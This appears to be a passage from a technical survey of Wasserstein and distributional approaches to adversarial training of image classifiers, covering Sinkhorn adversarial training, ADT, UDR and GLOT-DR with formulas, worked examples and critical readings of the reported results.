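These gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Dong and colleagues measured 70.9% accuracy for feature scattering under the same kind of PGD attack, but only 37.4% over their full suite, mostly because of the attack on features. Their own PGD-trained model scored 48.3% on the full suite, so feature scattering was about 11 points worse than PGD training, which it had seemed to beat by 25. The ablation is also in doubt, because Zhang and Wang ran it with PGD and the margin-based attack, which both missed much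 of the weakness.

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead put transport into the training loss. Their method, Sinkhorn adversarial training (SAT), generates attacks with ordinary PGD and then minimises

cross-entropy on the attacked batch + S_σ( clean outputs, attacked outputs )

The second term is a global term, computed on the whole batch. It starts from a smoothed transport cost between two sets of outputs, a and b:

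W_σ(a, b) = min over couplings π of E_π[ ‖u − v‖² ] + σ KL( π ‖ a ⊗ b )

Here u and v are outputs from the two sets, and a ⊗ b pairs them at random. The KL penalty pulls the coupling towards random pairing, which makes the minimum much faster to compute. Smoothing also gives a batch a nonzero cost against itself, so the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts that part:

S_σ(a, b) = W_σ(a, b) − ½ W_σ(a, a) − ½ W_σ(b, b)

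For small σ, this is close to exact transport. As σ grows, it approaches the squared distance between the two batch means. Bouniot and colleagues settled on σ = 1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 16/255 was 29.7% at that setting and 4.2% at σ = 0.01, the setting closest to exact transport and by far the worst.

SAT couples whole batches of clean and attacked examples and, unlike feature scattering, trains the model to bring them together. With perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it had 49.3% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 46.3% for PGD training, and it did relatively better against larger perturbations. On CIFAR-100, a method that aligns the means and covariances of the two batches sometimes did better than SAT against an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

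Bouniot and colleagues tested only that attack and PGD. They did not use AutoAttack, which had appeared the year before, so their results do not show that SAT's three-point advantage holds against stronger attacks. Feature scattering's robustness fell under stronger attacks, which is a reason for caution, although SAT, unlike feature scattering, generates its training attacks in the standard way.

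### A cloud of perturbations around each example

Dong and colleagues' adversarial distributional training (ADT) replaces the single attacked copy with a probability distribution over perturbations. They argue that training against one attack algorithm can leave a model vulnerable to others, and that PGD tends to find similar perturbations even from different starting points.

Averaging the loss over a distribution q is not enough to produce variety, because the best q would put all its mass on the worst perturbation, which is PGD training again. ADT therefore adds the entropy H(q), which is larger for more spread-out distributions:

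max over q of E_q[ ℓ(x + δ, y) ] + γ H(q)

Every δ must stay inside the usual pixel box. If q could take any form, its optimal density would be proportional to exp(ℓ/γ). Dong and colleagues write the weight γ as λ and set it to 0.01 in most of their experiments. At that value, a perturbation whose loss is 0.02 higher would be about seven times as likely.

In practice, q must come from a family of distributions that a computer can fit. The simplest version of ADT draws u from a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each input value and sets δ = ε · tanh(u), which keeps δ inside the box. Seven steps of gradient ascent adjust the means and variances, with five samples per step, so training takes roughly five times as long as PGD training. Two faster versions train a second network to produce the distribution from the image.

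The resulting perturbations were more varied than PGD's. For an ordinary network, the average Euclidean distance between perturbed copies of the same image was 1.95, against 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. The gain in robustness was smaller. Under the full suite of attacks, which did not include AutoAttack, the simplest version had 50.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 48.3% for PGD training, and both had 86.9% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies under attack were 27.1% and 24.5%. A gradient-free attack reduced accuracy less than the gradient-based ones, so these models showed no sign of the gradient masking that Li and colleagues later found in TRADES.

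ADT pairs each clean example x with a distribution of perturbed copies x', so q(x' | x) is random rather than deterministic. Its standard loss uses only x' and y. Dong and colleagues also tried the TRADES loss inside ADT, which compares the model's prediction on x with its predictions on the perturbed copies. At β = 6, this combination reached 54.2% accuracy over the full suite of attacks, compared with 52.6% for TRADES alone, and natural accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7%.

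Dong and colleagues regard ADT as essentially different from distributionally robust optimisation, because it looks for a distribution around each input and does not model a shift in the data. The two are closer when described in terms of couplings, because the distributions around the inputs together form one distribution in the W_∞ ball of radius ε. ADT searches that ball one example at a time and uses the entropy term to favour couplings that spread each image's mass.

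## Adding a clean copy to the uncertainty set: unified distributional robustness

TRADES compares each clean example with its attacked copy but attacks every example separately inside its own box. WRM penalizes movement at one rate for all the examples, but its loss depends only on the attacked copies. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, combine the two approaches by storing a clean copy of every input in the distribution that the adversary perturbs. They call the framework unified distributional robustness (UDR) because it yields Wasserstein versions of PGD training, TRADES and MART, a method similar to TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified examples.

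### Triples with a fixed clean copy

The construction starts by duplicating every input. Each training example (x, y) becomes a triple z = (x, x, y), and P_Δ is the distribution that puts equal mass on these triples. The adversary turns P_Δ into a distribution Q of triples z' = (x', x'', y') at the transport cost

C(z, z') = c(x, x') + ∞ · c(x, x'') + ∞ · 1{y' ≠ y}

Here c is an ordinary transport cost between inputs. The last factor is 1 if the label has changed and 0 otherwise, and ∞ · 0 counts as 0. The adversary can therefore move the first copy at a finite transport cost, but changing the second copy or the label makes the cost infinite.

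The uncertainty set contains every Q with W_C(P_Δ, Q) < ε. Each such Q has a coupling with P_Δ whose average cost is below ε. The average would be infinite if that coupling changed the label or the second copy with any positive probability, so Q consists entirely of triples (x', x, y). Sinha and colleagues had already used an infinite cost to hold labels fixed in WRM, and UDR does the same for the clean input.

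The clean copy also determines the coupling. A distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball specifies only where the mass ends up. Because each triple (x', x, y) also includes the starting point, the distance from P_Δ is the average of c(x, x') over the triples in Q.

Take again the points 0 and 1, with the same label, and suppose the adversarial data are 0.2 and 1.3. Let c be the distance moved and let the radius be 0.3. The ordinary ball contains this adversarial distribution, because the cheapest coupling costs 0.25. In the ball of triples, the pairing matters:

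| Triples in Q | Average cost | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0, y) and (1.3, 1, y) | 0.25 | yes |
| (1.3, 0, y) and (0.2, 1, y) | 1.05 | no |

The ball of triples is thus the set of couplings with the clean data as one marginal and an average cost below ε. This turns the search over couplings into a search over distributions, which standard Wasserstein theory already covers.

### Three losses on the same triple

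The loss can now be any function g(x', x, y). Write f(x) for the predicted probabilities and p_y(x) for the probability of the correct class. Bui and colleagues define three versions:

- UDR-PGD: CE(f(x), y) + β · CE(f(x'), y)
- UDR-TRADES: CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x') ‖ f(x) )
- UDR-MART: BCE(f(x), y) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( f(x') ‖ f(x) )

They put the attacked prediction first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the usual order in TRADES.

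Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020). Its motivation is that adversarial examples are defined only for inputs that the model classifies correctly, although a model in training gets some clean inputs wrong. In the form that Bui and colleagues use, the KL term has weight β(1 − p_y(x)), where p_y(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class on the clean image, so stability matters more when that probability is low. The weight is 0.1β if the probability is 0.9, and 0.7β if it is 0.3. Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds −log(1 − q) to the ordinary cross-entropy, where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. For a clean prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with the first class correct, BCE is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20.

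The original MART finds its attacks by maximising cross-entropy with the label, whereas UDR-MART maximises the pair loss. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that UDR-MART therefore generalises a slightly altered version of MART.

UDR-PGD does not really need the triples, because its clean term doesn't depend on x'. That term adds the same constant whatever the adversary does, so one could add it after solving the standard problem. The KL terms in the other two losses do need each x' to be paired with its own x.

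### The dual with a pair loss

Applied to triples, the standard dual becomes

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_{P_Δ}[ sup over z' of { g(z') − λC(z, z') } ] }

For a positive price λ, any z' with a changed label or a changed second copy has an infinite penalty, so it can never attain the supremum. Only x' remains free:

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ sup over x' of { g(x', x, y) − λc(x, x') } ] }

This is WRM's dual with ℓ(x') replaced by g(x', x, y). Training minimises the whole expression over θ and λ together.

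Bui and colleagues read Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem as requiring finite costs, so they supply their own proof for bounded losses. They cap the cost of large moves at a number n, apply the theorem, and let n grow. But their capped cost is still infinite for changes to the label or the second copy, so by their own reading the theorem would not apply. This gap in the proof looks harmless, at least for a finite training set, because the slack argument behind the standard dual also works with infinite costs.

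### A ridge penalty from a pair loss

A linear model shows what a pair loss does under this kind of budget. Let inputs be numbers, let f(x) = wx, and take only the comparison term as the loss: g = (f(x') − f(x))² = w²(x' − x)². With the cost c = (x' − x)², the dual is

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ sup over x' of (w² − λ)(x' − x)² ] }

If λ is below w², the adversary gains by moving without limit and the supremum is infinite. If λ is at least w², staying put is optimal and the supremum is zero. The cheapest admissible price is therefore λ = w², and the worst-case loss is

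w²ε

The primal problem gives the same answer directly. The loss is w² times the transport cost for every move, so an adversary who uses the whole budget achieves a loss of w²ε, no matter which examples move.

Adding the squared error on clean data gives the training objective E[(y − wx)²] + βεw². This is ridge regression, the standard method of fitting a line with a penalty on the squared weight. The penalty does not depend on the data. For comparison, the worst-case-only squared loss that Mehrabi and colleagues solved expands to

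clean error + 2√ε · |w| · √(clean error) + εw²

The middle term appears because that adversary exploits errors the model already makes. With a clean error of 5, w = 1 and ε = 0.25, the worst-case-only loss is about 7.49, while the pair loss with β = 1 is 5.25. The pair loss measures how far predictions move, regardless of whether the movement makes an error worse.

The example also shows the drawback of fixing λ. If λ stayed at 4, the penalty would be zero for every w between −2 and 2 and infinite outside that range. Training would then confine w to the range instead of shrinking it, so the ridge penalty appears only if λ can adjust to w.

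### Standard methods as special cases

Bui and colleagues prove that ordinary PGD training, TRADES and their version of MART are special cases of UDR. The proof needs a transport cost that becomes infinite at the edge of the box:

c̃(x, x') = c(x, x') if c(x, x') ≤ ε, and ∞ otherwise

With c̃ in place of c, the dual equals

E_P[ sup over x' with c(x, x') ≤ ε of g(x', x, y) ]

If c is the largest change to any pixel and g is the TRADES loss, this is the TRADES objective.

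For one example and any positive λ, the infinite cost outside the box restricts x' to the box, where ε − c(x, x') lies between 0 and ε. The quantity to minimise, the supremum of g + λ(ε − c(x, x')) over the box, is therefore at least the supremum of g alone and exceeds it by at most λε. This gap shrinks to zero as λ does. At λ = 0, the penalty also disappears outside the box, so the supremum runs over all inputs. It is at least as large as the supremum over the box, so it does not lower the infimum. Averaging over the examples completes the proof.

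The theorem holds because the budget constraint is redundant. The transport cost is cut off at ε and the average budget is also ε, so any attack that keeps every example inside its box meets the budget. Each example can therefore be perturbed independently of the others, and the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint tends to zero.

The UDR versions are more expressive than the standard ones, as Bui and colleagues conclude, but only in what the adversary can do. Other cost functions let it move some examples further by moving others less. Because g is the same function on both sides of the theorem, UDR-TRADES cannot express any loss that TRADES could not. UDR does have more modelling capacity than WRM, meaning that it can express a wider range of losses.

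### A softer limit and an adjustable price

The truncated cost has no useful gradient outside the box, so the algorithm replaces the wall with a steep slope:

ĉ(x, x') = c(x, x') if c(x, x') < ε, and ε + (c(x, x') − ε)/τ otherwise

As τ tends to zero, the penalty for leaving the box approaches a hard constraint. Bui and colleagues set τ to twice the attack's step size, so τ is 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and the transport cost per unit of distance is about 64 times as high outside the box as inside. Very small values of τ brought almost no gain in robustness, while τ = 1 cut natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.7%.

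For each batch, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start each x' at x plus uniform noise of up to ε per pixel. Then repeat k times: move every pixel by η in the direction that raises g, and pull x' back towards x by ηλ times the gradient of ĉ. Clip the result to the valid colour range, but not to the box. Call it x̂.
2. Update the price: λ ← λ − η_λ · ( ε − batch average of ĉ(x, x̂) ).
3. Update θ with the gradient of g(x̂, x, y), using the predictions at both x and x̂.

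The bracketed term in the λ update is the derivative of the dual with respect to λ, so the update is a gradient descent step. If the attacks use less than the budget, λ falls and the next attacks go further. If they exceed the budget, λ rises. In WRM, the user sets λ. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, a later method, avoids the dual altogether on the grounds that minimising over λ is computationally intractable.

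Bui and colleagues argue that the adjustable penalty λ brings global information into each attack, because examples that move far raise the penalty on moving all the others. The link is weak, though, because once λ is set, each example's search doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

The code also departs from the dual for practical reasons. On MNIST, the gradient of the distance was about 600 times larger than that of the loss, so a single combined step would have moved x' straight back to the clean image. The code therefore uses one step to increase the loss and a separate step to pull x' towards the clean image. For CIFAR-10, the pull uses squared Euclidean distance, which acts on all pixels, but the update to the dual variable uses the largest pixel change, so the two steps no longer optimise exactly the same function.

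It is also hard to tell how λ changed in the image experiments. Bui and colleagues report that it fell to zero during training and stayed there, because the average distance was generally below ε. But on CIFAR-10 they measured an average largest pixel change of 0.034 by epoch 200, which is above the budget of 0.031 and should have raised λ. With λ at zero, nothing pulls x' back, so ten steps of 2/255 from a start within 8/255 could move a pixel by as much as 28/255. Yet every measured change was within 1.1ε. Either λ stayed above zero on these images, or something that the pseudocode omits limited the perturbations.

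### Results against the standard methods

Bui and colleagues ran their main experiments with a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the training budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, the last being less than a third of the usual 8/255. They set β to 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART on the CIFAR datasets, and to 1 for all methods on MNIST. They tested each model against 200-step PGD, AutoAttack and B&B, an attack that starts from a PGD result and refines it using the model's decisions.

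Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all nine comparisons (standard version first, UDR version second):

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

The consistency is encouraging, but several gains are small. Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so the 0.8-point gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 amounts to eight images. They also write that UDR-PGD beats PGD training by over 3% against every attack on both CIFAR datasets. In their table, the gain is that large in only one of six cases, the PGD attack on CIFAR-100, where it is 3.4 points. The other five gains range from 1.8 to 2.9 points.

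On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.4% for TRADES, fell from 81.9% to 80.1% for MART, and stayed at 86.4% for PGD training.

A second set of experiments on CIFAR-10 used a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and all 10,000 test images. It added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
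|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
| TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% |
| AWP | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% |

These gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points are the most reliable estimate of what UDR adds, and each came with some loss of natural accuracy. But Bui and colleagues report one figure per model and no spread over random seeds. They claim better robustness than recently listed methods on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, but leave out of that comparison an AWP version of TRADES listed there at 56.17%.

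Other attacks produced larger differences. C&W is an optimisation-based attack that searches for small Euclidean changes, and none of these models trained on perturbations of that kind. In its mildest setting, accuracy was 47.31% for UDR-PGD and 40.85% for PGD training, but UDR improved TRADES by only 1.5 points. Against adversarial images made for other models, the UDR versions were 1 to 2 points more accurate on average.

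The largest difference between UDR-TRADES and standard TRADES appeared under an attack stronger than those used in training. On MNIST, with a PGD budget of 0.4 instead of 0.3, UDR-TRADES kept 94.5% accuracy and standard TRADES kept 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, with the budget doubled to 16/255, UDR-TRADES kept 20.7% and standard TRADES 18.9%. The MNIST result could partly reflect gradient masking, since Bui and colleagues used only PGD at the larger budgets. The UDR models may also have trained on larger perturbations, because the pull-back on MNIST acts on a single pixel at each step, and forty steps of 0.01 can carry the other pixels well past 0.3.

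### Soft limit or clean copy?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the clean copy, because the standard and UDR versions minimise the same loss. They differ in how the algorithm limits the perturbation. Standard TRADES and MART already compare f(x) with f(x'), and the ResNet18 baseline for PGD training includes the clean cross-entropy.

The WideResNet results for PGD training show that the soft limit can help without any clean copy in the loss. To match published baselines, Bui and colleagues dropped the clean cross-entropy from both versions, leaving a loss that depends only on x' and y. UDR still gained 0.86 points, the largest improvement of the three.

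A further run on CIFAR-100, with the usual training budget of 8/255, showed the same pattern. Under PGD attacks of that size, UDR raised the accuracy of PGD training from 22.8% to 26.5%. The gains were smaller for TRADES (30.3% to 30.8%) and MART (32.0% to 32.3%), the two methods whose losses use the pairing of clean and adversarial examples.

Some of the benefit could come simply from larger perturbations. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, 78% of the pixel changes in UDR-PGD lay slightly outside the box. Bui and colleagues checked this by giving ordinary PGD training a larger box:

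| Training method | PGD attack at 8/255 | Average gain over six attack sizes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ε = 0.031 | 46.0% | baseline |
| PGD training, ε = 0.034 | 46.7% | +0.75 |
| PGD training, ε = 0.037 | 44.9% | −0.07 |
| UDR-PGD, ε = 0.031 | 48.9% | +3.08 |

Matching UDR's average perturbation size recovered about a quarter of the gain. Training with a box of 16/255, or growing or shrinking the box between 8/255 and 16/255 on a schedule, also fell short of UDR-PGD. The rest of the gain presumably comes from letting the perturbation size vary, although this check used only PGD as the attack.

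An experiment on artificial data suggests how that might work. Bui and colleagues placed a small cluster of one class (10% of the data) beside two clusters of the other class (50% and 40%). UDR-PGD moved examples near the decision boundary further than the hard limit of 1 and left the distant cluster almost in place. The trained boundary shifted towards the small cluster, making that cluster less robust and the larger one next to it more robust. Under attacks of size 2, accuracy was 82.6% for UDR-PGD and 74.5% for PGD training.

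A shared budget should produce this trade-off, but the image experiments don't test it directly because their attacks perturb each image separately. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* makes the same criticism of the field, noting that even papers that motivated their training methods with distributional threats tested those methods with pointwise attacks.

Only the comparison between UDR-PGD and WRM tests a loss that includes the clean copy against one that does not. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, UDR-PGD reached 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.4% natural accuracy, while WRM reached 39.8% and 83.7%. Lowering λ raised WRM's robust accuracy to 45.2%, slightly above UDR-PGD's, but cut its natural accuracy to 71.6%. The clean cross-entropy may well explain part of the difference in natural accuracy. However, the two methods also differ in their transport cost and in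 how they set λ, and a clean cross-entropy term can be added to a loss without using a joint distribution.

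## Many perturbed copies and a batch-level term: how GLOT-DR is built

UDR gives the adversary one movable copy of each image and computes its loss one example at a time. In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues give each image several movable copies and add a loss term for the whole batch. Their method, GLOT-DR (Global-Local Optimal Transport based Distributional Robustness), first appeared in March 2022. Bui and Le, listed first and second on the UDR paper, also worked on GLOT-DR.

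GLOT-DR is meant for four tasks, including robustness to adversarial examples. In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled images of one kind, such as product photos, and unlabelled images of the kind it will face, such as webcam pictures. Domain generalisation is harder because the model has several labelled sources but no data from the target domain. In semi-supervised learning, only part of a single dataset has labels.

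### A whole batch as one point

Take the case of a single labelled domain. Draw a batch of B clean examples (x_i, y_i), which serve as anchors for the perturbed copies, and repeat each one n + 1 times. Number the copies of each anchor from 0 to n. The whole collection is a single point Z, and the adversary turns it into another collection Z' with entries (x'_ij, y'_ij), where i is the anchor and j the copy. The transport cost has three parts:

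ρ(Z, Z') = ∞ · Σ_i ‖x_i − x'_i0‖^q + Σ_i Σ_{j≥1} ‖x_i − x'_ij‖^q + ∞ · Σ_i Σ_j ρ_l(y_i, y'_ij)

The first part is infinite if copy 0 moves, so that copy stays clean. The second penalizes moving copies 1 to n. The third uses ρ_l, a distance between labels, and is infinite if any label changes. The third part does not apply to unlabelled images.

The uncertainty set contains every distribution of Z' that some coupling with the clean distribution reaches at a cost of

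( E[ ρ(Z, Z') ] )^(1/q) ≤ ε

With B = 1 and n = 1, Z' contains a clean image, one movable copy and their label, which is the triple that UDR uses. With B = 2 and n = 2, it contains six images, two fixed and four movable. A loss on Z' can compare any two of them, not just an image with its own copy as in a triple. Phan and colleagues need this larger collection for their batch-level term.

### The loss on a batch

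The loss has three terms, with weights α and β:

r(Z') = α r^l + β r^g + L

L is the classification loss, the sum of every copy's cross-entropy with its label. The sum starts at copy 0, the clean image, so n = 4 gives five cross-entropies for each anchor.

The local term r^l adds up a dissimilarity s(x_i, x'_ij) between the prediction on each anchor and the prediction on each of its perturbed copies. GLOT-DR uses the average of the KL divergence in both directions:

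s(x, x') = ½ KL( f(x) ‖ f(x') ) + ½ KL( f(x') ‖ f(x) )

For the earlier pair of predictions, with divergences of 0.23 and 0.31, s is 0.27. TRADES uses only the first direction and UDR-TRADES only the second.

The global term r^g is usually a transport distance between two groups of images in the batch, and its form depends on the task. In the theorem about the worst-case distribution, r^g may depend only on the clean copies.

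### One coupling for each distribution

Training chooses θ to minimise the highest expected loss r(Z') over distributions in the uncertainty set. A lemma replaces this search with one over couplings γ that have the clean distribution as their first marginal and meet the budget. Every distribution in the set has such a coupling with the same expected loss, because the loss depends only on Z'. Conversely, the second marginal of any such coupling lies in the set, because the Wasserstein distance is a minimum over couplings and so cannot exceed the budget either.

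As in UDR, the clean copies are fixed, so each distribution of Z' has only one coupling with a finite transport cost. The lemma therefore restates the problem in a more convenient form, in which the adversary chooses only the perturbation rule q(Z' | Z).

### Each copy in its own ball

The next step sends the order q to infinity. (The exponent q and the perturbation rule q(· | ·) are different things.) Let M be the largest distance that any copy of any anchor moves, ignoring events of probability zero. A batch has Bn movable copies, so the cost ρ is at most Bn · M^q, and

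( E[ρ] )^(1/q) ≤ (Bn)^(1/q) · M

The factor (Bn)^(1/q) tends to 1. In the other direction, for any distance M' below M, a copy moves further than M' with some probability m > 0, so the left-hand side is at least m^(1/q) · M', which tends to M'. The limit is therefore M, and the budget requires every copy to stay within ε of its own anchor.

The published proof of this step has a gap, because it includes only the probability of moving exactly the maximum distance. For a smooth density over a ball, that probability is zero, so the formula in the proof would give a limit of zero. The two bounds show that the conclusion is still correct.

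At a finite order, by contrast, all the copies share one budget. Suppose q = 2 and a batch has 128 anchors with two movable copies each. If all 256 copies move equally far, each can move at most ε/16, since 256 · (ε/16)² = ε². The adversary could also move one copy by ε and leave the other 255 alone. Because the budget is an average over batches, it could even leave 99 of every 100 batches untouched and use 100ε² on the remaining one, enough to move one copy by 10ε.

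None of these trades is possible at order infinity, so GLOT-DR allows the same perturbations as PGD training, TRADES and ADT, apart from the number of copies. It therefore lacks the extra freedom that distinguishes a finite-order Wasserstein adversary from a pointwise one, whereas UDR is designed to keep some of that freedom with a soft limit.

### The density around an anchor

Phan and colleagues add an entropy bonus, as ADT does, so that the copies spread out. For a given batch of anchors, the adversary maximises

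E_q[ r(Z') ] + (1/κ) H(q)

over densities q on the movable copies, with each copy inside its ball. H is the entropy, and κ is the inverse temperature, which the paper writes as λ. A large κ makes the entropy bonus small and favours damaging perturbations.

To solve this, let C be the integral of exp(κ r(Z')) over all the allowed positions of the copies, and let q* = exp(κ r) / C. KL divergence works for densities too, with an integral in place of the sum. Writing out KL(q ‖ q*) and rearranging gives

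E_q[ r ] + (1/κ) H(q) = (1/κ) log C − (1/κ) KL( q ‖ q* )

C does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best choice. The paper reaches the same answer with Lagrange multipliers.

The rest of the theorem follows from the shape of r. The global term and the clean cross-entropy don't involve the movable copies, so they multiply exp(κ r) and C by the same factor and cancel. What remains is a sum with one entry for each copy, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Given the anchors, the copies are therefore independent, each with density

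q(x' | x, y) ∝ exp{ κ [ α s(x, x') + ℓ(x', y) ] } for ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. For an unlabelled anchor the ℓ term is missing. As κ tends to zero, the density approaches uniform noise in the ball. As κ grows, it concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss.

This density mixes the attacks of PGD training and TRADES. In the earlier three-class example, PGD training ranked perturbation A, which made the model predict the wrong class, above B, while TRADES ranked B above A. Under GLOT-DR, A has the higher density if α is below about 0.57, and B does if α is above that.

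The cancellation also means that the global term does not affect the attack, and the theorem allows a batch-level term only under this condition. The term adds the same amount to the objective wherever the copies go, so one could leave it out of the worst-case problem and add it to the training loss afterwards.

### Where the closed form comes from

Phan and colleagues present it as an advantage that their solution needs no dual problem, which they consider inconvenient because of the minimisation over the transport price λ. The entropy bonus and the batch construction are not what removes that price. With the same bonus and a finite order, the best density would be

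q(x' | x, y) ∝ exp{ κ [ α s(x, x') + ℓ(x', y) − λ ‖x' − x‖^q ] }

with λ set so that the average cost fits the budget. The copies would still be independent given λ, but someone would have to find λ, as UDR does by adjusting it after every batch. At order infinity there is no shared budget and so nothing to price. The convenience comes from choosing an easier adversary.

The adversary's objective also differs slightly from the training objective. After finding q*, the paper substitutes it into the expected loss without the entropy bonus. The natural training step keeps the sampled copies fixed and lowers the loss there. That step follows the gradient of (1/κ) log C, the adversary's best value with the bonus included. The gradient of the printed objective has another term, because changing θ also changes the density from which the copies are sampled. The step is reasonable in practice and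 plays the same role as Danskin's theorem in WRM, but it optimises the regularised problem.

The printed solution mistakenly assigns copy 0 of a labelled image a density over the ball, even though the infinite transport cost keeps that copy fixed. The sampling procedure avoids this error by drawing only copies 1 to n.

### An inverse temperature of 0.1

The appendix gives the value of κ as 0.1. At that value, the density hardly distinguishes between harmless and damaging perturbations. Raising the loss by some amount g multiplies the density by exp(κg):

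| κ | Loss higher by 0.02 | Loss higher by 0.5 | Loss higher by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 148 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 5 × 10²¹ | about 10²¹⁷ |

The bottom row corresponds to ADT, whose usual entropy weight of 0.01 is the same as κ = 100.

A cross-entropy gap of 5 is large, equivalent to the difference between giving the correct class a probability of 0.95 and giving it about 0.006. Suppose the whole exponent, α s + ℓ, varies by no more than 5 within the ball. Then at κ = 0.1 no region of the ball can receive more than 1.65 times its probability under uniform noise. If one uniform random perturbation in a million fools the model, fewer than two in a million drawn from this density do. Exact sampling would therefore amount to training on slightly biased random noise, which is a poor substitute for an attack.

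A larger α can make the local term sharper. In the domain-adaptation experiments α was 5, so a difference of 1 in s multiplies the density by 1.65. In one domain-generalisation experiment the base value was 50, which would make the factor 148. The paper gives no α for its adversarial robustness experiment.

κ may not be 0.1. That number appears at the end of a passage on smoothing the transport distance in the global term, and it may be the weight on that smoothing, which the passage describes only as small and positive. It may also be the weight on the entropy, 1/κ, in which case κ is 10 and the density is much more selective. The README of the public code for *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* gives no value for κ and refers users to the scripts for each experiment.

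### Sampling with copies that repel each other

Sampling directly from the density would require computing C, an integral over thousands of pixel values. GLOT-DR instead uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which needs only the gradient of the log-density. That gradient doesn't depend on C, because log C is constant.

*Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization* (Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines a distribution over the adversarial examples in a ball around each input and presents PGD training, TRADES and VAT as special cases. GLOT-DR uses the same idea and adds the Wasserstein derivation and the global term.

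SVGD moves all n copies of an anchor together. It uses a kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2h²)), which is 1 when two copies coincide and falls towards zero as they separate. The width h sets how quickly it falls. For each anchor (x, y), the sampler works as follows:

1. Start with n copies x'_1, …, x'_n in the ball around x.
2. At each copy, compute the gradient of the log-density, v_j = κ ∇[ α s(x, x'_j) + ℓ(x'_j, y) ].
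3. Move every copy i by η/n times the sum over j of k(x'_j, x'_i) · [ v_j + (x'_i − x'_j)/h² ], where η is the step size.
4. Project any copy that has left the ball back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The training step then lowers the full loss, global term included, at the resulting copies.

The bracket in step 3 has two parts, which *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* calls the driving term and the repulsive term. The driving term moves a copy towards higher loss, along its own gradient and those of nearby copies. The repulsive term pushes the copy away from its neighbours.

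For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, two copies are at 0.2 and 0.4, and α s + ℓ rises with slope 1 everywhere. With h = 0.5, the kernel between the copies is 0.92. With η = 0.1 and κ = 1, one step moves them to about 0.26 and 0.53, so both climb and the gap widens. If κ is 0.1 instead, they move to about 0.17 and 0.45, because repulsion now dominates and pushes the lower copy to a point with lower loss.

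With only one copy, the repulsion disappears and the kernel equals 1. Step 3 reduces to x' ← x' + ηκ ∇[ α s + ℓ ], which is ordinary projected gradient ascent with the step size scaled by κ. The algorithm then searches for a single high-loss point, much as PGD does, and does not represent a density. Setting κ = 0.1 therefore slows the search when there is only one copy, whereas in the theorem it makes the perturbations nearly random.

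How slowly the copies move depends on settings that the paper reports only for some tasks. The handwritten-digit experiments used 15 iterations with η = 0.002, and some runs used a single copy. At κ = 0.1, a gradient of length 10 at every step would move a copy a total Euclidean distance of 0.03 across all pixels. For an image of the same size with colours from 0 to 1, the corners of a box with the usual budget of 8/255 are 1.74 from its centre. Unless the gradients are very large or the code rescales them, such a copy would stay close to its anchor. The paper doesn't report the sampler's number of copies, number of iterations or step size for the adversarial attack experiment.

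SVGD also does not produce the independent samples that the theorem requires. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow* (2017) describes it as a deterministic algorithm that moves a set of points to reduce their KL divergence from the target. The paper also proves that the points converge to the target distribution, but the result is asymptotic, and most GLOT-DR experiments use between one and four copies. Those copies also depend on each other, since each one pushes the others away. This may well help training, because four copies that repel each other cover more of the ball than four independent draws would. The projection, however, can leave copies exactly on the edge of the ball, where the theoretical density has no mass.

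The kernel measures distance between pixels, so it keeps the images apart but doesn't ensure that they affect the model differently. SVGD has a similar problem when the points are neural network weights. *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* reports that two networks can have very different weights and nearly the same outputs, and that one group of researchers therefore based the repulsive term on the outputs. GLOT-DR could do the same by comparing the model's predictions on the copies.

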